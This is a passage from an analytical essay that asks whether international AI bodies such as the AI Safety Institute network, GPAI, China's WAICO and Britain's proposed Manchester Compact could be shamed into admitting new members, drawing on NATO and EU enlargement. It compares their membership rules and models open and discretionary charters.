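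He had also disclosed an American proposal to let Ukraine into NATO if it gave up the part of the Donbas that it still held. Ukraine has so far refused to withdraw, and Russia rejected Ukrainian membership in any case, as The Jerusalem Post's *Russia rules out Ukraine joining NATO as peace talks continue* reported. If the offer was serious, Washington was treating membership as something to trade in a peace settlement. A government that felt bound by the 2008 promise would not make membership conditional on Ukraine giving up territory.

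On the day Rutte spoke, the German chancellor, Friedrich Merz, called it a "mistake" not to have admitted Ukraine in 2008, according to Euronews' *Merz says it was a 'mistake' not to admit Ukraine into NATO* (2026). Germany, under an earlier chancellor, had been one of the two main opponents at Bucharest. Merz's foreign minister, speaking to the assembly in Berlin, kept to the formula that Ukraine's path was irreversible.

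## Whether an AI agency's own principles could force it to enlarge

Governments have begun to set up international bodies for artificial intelligence (AI), and several of the founding texts treat the technology's benefits and dangers as everyone's concern. If such a body turned a country away, its members might face the charge of hypocrisy that eastern leaders brought against the West in the 1990s. No study has tested whether that charge would persuade them to admit it, so any prediction about how they would respond to shaming is an inference from the European cases.

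### The AI bodies that exist in late 2026

No international agency yet has the power to inspect or license advanced AI. In 2023 the leaders of OpenAI suggested one similar to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites. António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, welcomed the idea. OpenAI's short proposal covered inspections and audits but not which states could join. The IAEA's statute requires the agency to vote on each new member and to find it able and willing to carry out its obligations.

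The closest thing to a safety club is the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, a group of government institutes that test AI models. Ten members launched it in November 2024, and its *Mission Statement* (2024) described them as technical organisations that "aim to advance AI safety". In December 2025 they renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science and made Britain its coordinator, according to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*. The new name omits the word "safety", as MLex noted in *International Network of AI Safety Institutes renamed without 'safety'* (2025).

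In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) listed the same ten members of the International Network of AI Safety Institutes as in 2024: Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, Britain and the United States. The announcement of their first meeting had called them the "initial" members. *Key questions for the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (Adan, Guest and Araujo, 2024) observed that the network had no formal procedure for deciding who was eligible. American officials announced the first list. Kenya got a seat, but Germany and Italy did not get seats of their own, although they had signed the network's founding statement (CSIS, *The AI Safety Institute International Network*, 2024).

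The Global Partnership on AI (GPAI) has clearer rules. Fifteen founding members launched it in 2020, and in 2024 it joined forces with the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich democracies. GPAI was previously open to countries that endorsed a set of shared values, and a steering committee then assessed each applicant. OECD's *About our work, partnerships and governance* now states that the partnership "encourages new countries to join, subject to consensus among the full membership".

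Twenty-nine states signed the founding agreement of China's World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO) in Shanghai on 16 July 2026. Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026) records eight more signatures at the end of that month, and by 9 November there were 38 founding members. The agreement takes effect after three ratifications. The Chinese outlet Yicai reported on 9 November that China had become the first to ratify.

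China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026) gives WAICO's aim as the development of AI in a "beneficial, safe and fair direction for the benefit of all humanity". According to an article-by-article review by Magliveras (2026), a professor of international law, the agreement promises an "open, fair, just and non-discriminatory environment" for AI and opens membership to all states without naming criteria, although the organization's Council must approve each application. Guterres attended the signing, and Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026) quotes him telling the conference that followed, "Every nation needs a seat at the table."

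The UN has a scientific panel on AI and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which met for the first time in July 2026. Magliveras writes that neither can produce binding rules. Rhetorical entrapment does not apply to either body, because the panel consists of individual experts and the dialogue is open to every UN member, so no state is waiting to join.

Britain wants the G20 group of large economies, which it will chair in 2027, to agree to a "Manchester Compact" on AI. The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) sets out four guardrails. People should be able to tell when AI is going wrong and step in, developers should be open about risks and report incidents quickly, independent experts should check how developers manage those risks, and AI should serve the public good. Prime Minister Andy Burnham addressed the appeal to "nations", but the announcement has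 no rule on who may sign.

### Which conditions for entrapment are present

The table applies five conditions drawn from the European debate. The judgments are inferences from what each body has published.

| Condition | Testing network | GPAI | WAICO | Manchester Compact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear membership norm | Absent | Partly present: shared values, then consensus | Present, but with no criteria | Absent so far |
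| Valued common identity | Weak | Partly present | Weak | Absent so far |
| Public commitment to admit others | Weak | Present | Strong | Unclear |
| Insiders who want enlargement | Unknown | Unknown | Present: China | Probably Britain |
| Applicants who meet the standard | No standard to judge by | Unknown | Almost any state | No standard to judge by |

WAICO comes closest to making a promise that outsiders could hold its members to, but keeping that promise requires little of them. China Central Television reported that joining would not place unnecessary constraints on a country's own AI development. The members do not promise to defend one another, and so far they have no large common budget to share. Western leaders during the Cold War were in much the same position when they praised a Europe open to all its peoples.

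That could change if WAICO succeeds. Its first priority is to help developing countries with training and technology, and SESEC's *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation* (2026) observes that most WAICO members have limited technical capabilities. If China began distributing something scarce through the organization, such as computing power, existing recipients would have the same reason to resist poor newcomers as Spain and Greece had in the EU.

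They would find it harder to act on that reason, because no single member has a veto. WAICO's Council seeks consensus first, but if that fails, it can decide by a two-thirds vote of the members present and voting. A quorum is two thirds of all members. If the Council applies this rule to applications, 26 of the 38 founding members would make a quorum, and 18 votes could then admit a state over the objections of the other eight. Shaming matters most where one reluctant government can block everyone else. Under WAICO's rule, an applicant's supporters can outvote a small group of opponents without shaming anyone.

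Taiwan, which makes many of the world's most advanced chips, would be a harder case. China regards it as part of its territory, so Beijing could uphold the rule that any state may join while denying that Taiwan is a state. A brakeman who argues this way accepts the norm but disputes that it covers the case. The other members would be unlikely to challenge this argument, since they chose to join an organization that China leads.

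A common identity is the condition these bodies most clearly lack. By the 1990s the EU's members had spent decades describing themselves as a community of democracies. The testing network, by contrast, changed its name, and the purpose stated in it, thirteen months after its launch. WAICO professes respect for national sovereignty and "civilizational diversity", which members can accept while having little in common. GPAI's shared values are closer to the EU's model, but a government can endorse a list of principles without feeling that its standing depends on them.

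It is also hard to tell which members of the testing network want it to grow. Britain is the most likely to. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Andy Burnham seeks global AI deal via UK G20 presidency* that Burnham was pitching the country as an "honest broker" for a global agreement, and in November he offered other countries the expertise of the AI Security Institute. But help from the institute is closer to association than membership, because it carries no vote. Kenya is the only country that belongs to both the testing network and WAICO. It could reasonably ask why its African neighbors should have a place in one and not the other, although there is no public sign that it has done so.

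Without a published standard, an excluded state can't show that it has met one. Adan and colleagues named China and the United Arab Emirates as countries outside the network whose AI development was close to the frontier. That makes them relevant to the network's work but doesn't qualify them for membership the way meeting the Copenhagen criteria qualified Poland.

### Safety as a reason to admit and a reason to refuse

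The case for expecting entrapment starts with how these bodies describe the danger. Adan and colleagues argue for a larger network partly because unsafe AI could harm any country, for example through autonomous cyberattacks. They add that more members would make safety standards more consistent and the network more legitimate.

In one respect this argument is stronger than the one the eastern candidates had. The EU could exclude Poland and remain fairly safe from whatever went wrong there. But if an AI agency's members believe that one badly tested model anywhere could harm everyone, excluding a country that builds such models defeats the agency's purpose. The excluded government could quote the members' warnings and ask whether they meant them.

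However, a global danger is a reason to have every country follow the rules, but not necessarily to give every country a vote on them. A member reluctant to enlarge could invite the applicant to adopt the agency's tests, report incidents to it and attend its meetings, while letting only the founders make decisions.

Adan and colleagues propose an arrangement of this sort with three tiers. Core members would vote and see everything the network shares. Associate members would join working groups and see some of it, but would not vote, and observers would take part only in particular projects. They suggest bringing in selected Chinese experts and research organizations as associates or observers, because the United States and its allies might be reluctant to include the Chinese government. This is a sensible compromise, but it recreates the starting point of the suasion game, in which outsiders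 are offered association instead of membership.

Members could also cite safety as a principled reason to keep a country out. A testing institute may learn how to get dangerous capabilities out of a model, or how well a model can help with a cyberattack. Adan and colleagues list possible newcomers' weaker cybersecurity as a drawback of enlargement, and suggest that institutes might share their most sensitive methods only with partners that already exchange intelligence. The Manchester Compact itself calls for keeping AI "out of the hands of bad actors", and a government could use that phrase against an applicant without contradicting its own statements about safety for all.

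In the EU, the brakemen's argument that deepening should come first lost much of its force in 1993, as the members came close to ratifying the Maastricht Treaty. An objection based on secrecy might not weaken in the same way. Although a country can prove that it has set up a testing institute, it can hardly prove that it will never steal or misuse what it learns there. The objection may even grow stronger, because a leak does more damage as models become more capable.

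Supporters of an applicant would have two good answers. The first is that secrecy justifies withholding particular files but not refusing membership. Members of the testing network already accept something like this among themselves. According to UK AISI, a paper by Canada's institute argues for maximum transparency about how evaluators work, with "selective disclosure" to hold back details such as data on biological weapons or ways of defeating a model's safeguards. Adan and colleagues likewise list things that institutes could share at very low risk, including evaluation software and definitions of an AI incident.

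The other answer is to demand consistency. If the members say that an applicant's computer security is too weak, its supporters can ask for a written security standard and an audit of the existing members against it. A founding member that failed the audit would find it awkward to vote against an applicant that had passed. The EU did manage to require candidates to protect minorities in ways it had never required of its own members, but those candidates badly needed to join and had no alternative.

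The competing norm seems likely to favor refusing a strategic rival when the club handles dangerous information. It would be a much weaker reason to turn away a friendly country with a secure institute, or to keep anyone out of a club that only publishes guidance.

### Whether the United States and China could be shamed

Schimmelfennig's theory requires members to want one another's respect, but the two countries that matter most for advanced AI show little sign of wanting respect from each other. Chatham House's *How the UK should push for safer AI* (2026) warns that Britain needs the support of both countries for its G20 plan to succeed.

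NIST (2026), the American standards agency, wrote that the US institute would "continue to advocate for U.S. interests" in the testing network's discussions. Because the United States says openly that it takes part for its own benefit, critics have few professed ideals to quote back at it. CSIS also appealed to US interests in 2024, when it recommended the network to American readers partly as a way to extend US leadership.

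China has made much larger promises of openness, so refusing an American application to WAICO would be embarrassing. The United States is unlikely to apply, however, and the promises remain untested in the case where keeping them would be most inconvenient. Magliveras thinks that the organization's promoters are aiming at Asia, Africa and possibly Latin America, and are not much concerned with Western states. An assessment published by CEIAS, a Central European research institute, calls WAICO a vehicle for "Beijing's alternative to rights-based AI governance". If each side sees the other's organization as a rival project, neither has much reason to care about the other's disapproval.

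Both may still care what third countries think. When China says that AI should benefit all humanity, its audience includes governments in Africa and Southeast Asia, as well as American allies that hope to sell technology there. A country that the testing network turned down could complain to the same audience, and it could also join WAICO. An applicant with two organizations to choose from has more bargaining power than the eastern candidates of the 1990s had, because it can credibly threaten to go elsewhere.

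The two clubs might therefore enlarge because they are competing for members. From outside, this would look much like entrapment, since both clubs would make generous speeches and then admit more states. A test case that could separate the two explanations is an applicant that met a club's standard but had no strategic value and no interest in the rival club. If the members admitted it after some public embarrassment, rivalry could not easily explain the decision.

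Entrapment is more plausible among the other members of the testing network. Canada, Japan, South Korea, Britain and the EU cooperate on many subjects and have some reason to value a reputation for keeping their word, so they might shame one another into supporting an applicant. They probably could not then persuade the United States, which held to three invitations at NATO's Madrid summit even though a majority of the allies wanted more.

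### One refusal under two charters

Suppose ten states form a club to test advanced AI models and share the results. They publish three requirements for membership: a working national institute, an outside audit of its computer security, and a law that makes developers report serious incidents. An eleventh state meets all three. One member wants to keep it out because the two countries' AI companies compete.

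Under an open charter, any state that passes the tests has a right to join. A member that opposes the admission must then act visibly to stop it. It can dispute the public audit results, propose a fourth test after the applicant has passed the first three, or persuade the other members to ignore their own charter. Any of these steps could lead others to ask what has changed.

Under a discretionary charter, the members may admit a state by unanimous decision, so a member that opposes an applicant can delay its admission by withholding consent, without breaking any rule. Meanwhile, the members can go on welcoming the applicant's progress for years, as the EU has done in the Western Balkans.

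Suppose the opponent loses 6 units by looking inconsistent under the open charter and 2 under the discretionary one, on the scale used earlier to explain the trap. The loss is larger under the open charter because a club that ignores its own membership rule also weakens its rules on testing and reporting.

| Opponent's loss if the state joins | Open charter (refusing costs 6) | Discretionary charter (refusing costs 2) |
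|---|---|---|
| 1: a friendly state with little at stake | Admit | Admit |
| 4: a commercial competitor | Admit | Refuse |
| 8: a rival suspected of stealing secrets | Refuse | Refuse |

These numbers are invented, but the pattern does not depend on the exact figures. The charter changes the outcome only when the loss from admission lies between the two losses from refusing. An open charter would help the commercial competitor get in, but it would not force the club to admit a state that a member feared, because that member would rather break the charter or leave.

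The voting rule can affect the outcome even if no member feels shame. Suppose each of the ten members has a 10 percent chance of objecting, independently of the others. The chance that none objects is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35 percent, so a club that requires unanimity would probably refuse. To make admission more likely than not, supporters would have to reduce each member's chance of objecting to below about 6.7 percent. In practice, allies often object together, which makes unanimity somewhat easier to reach than this calculation suggests.

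Real agreements fall at several points between the two charters. The treaty for ITER, an international fusion-energy project, is strongly discretionary: its accession article, which the Russian legal database Garant reproduces, lets any state join after "a unanimous decision of the Council", which also sets the conditions. i-law's *The Ratification of Maritime Conventions* includes a 1999 agreement on ship inspections in West and Central Africa that combines the two approaches. A maritime authority may join if it complies with published criteria and all the authorities that have already accepted the agreement consent.

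Entrapment probably has the most influence when members publish criteria for joining but keep a veto, because an applicant that meets the criteria can ask in public what else is missing. If the members publish no criteria, an applicant can't prove that it deserves to join. If they grant a legal right to join and let a court enforce it, a refused state can sue and no longer needs to shame anyone. The EU's treaties left admission to the members' discretion, and the Copenhagen criteria gave candidates a standard to meet.

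In the invented club, a discretionary charter could therefore become harder to use over time. Each speech saying that membership is open to every country that meets the standard would raise the opponent's penalty for refusing above 2, and once it passed 4 the opponent would do better to give way. The opponent might give way only formally, by admitting the state and then moving the most sensitive results into a smaller group. The newcomer would have a seat and a vote but would see little more than an associate does.

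A government that foresaw that an AI agency could be forced by its own principles to admit new members would argue over the charter before the agency existed, rather than over applicants later. If it expected membership to bring access to secrets or a say over its own companies, it would insist on a veto and vague criteria. It would accept an open charter more readily if the agency asked little of its members. Agencies with open charters may therefore admit more states than closed ones mainly because their members had less to lose. In that case, a researcher who compared the two would overestimate how much the promise of openness increased admissions.
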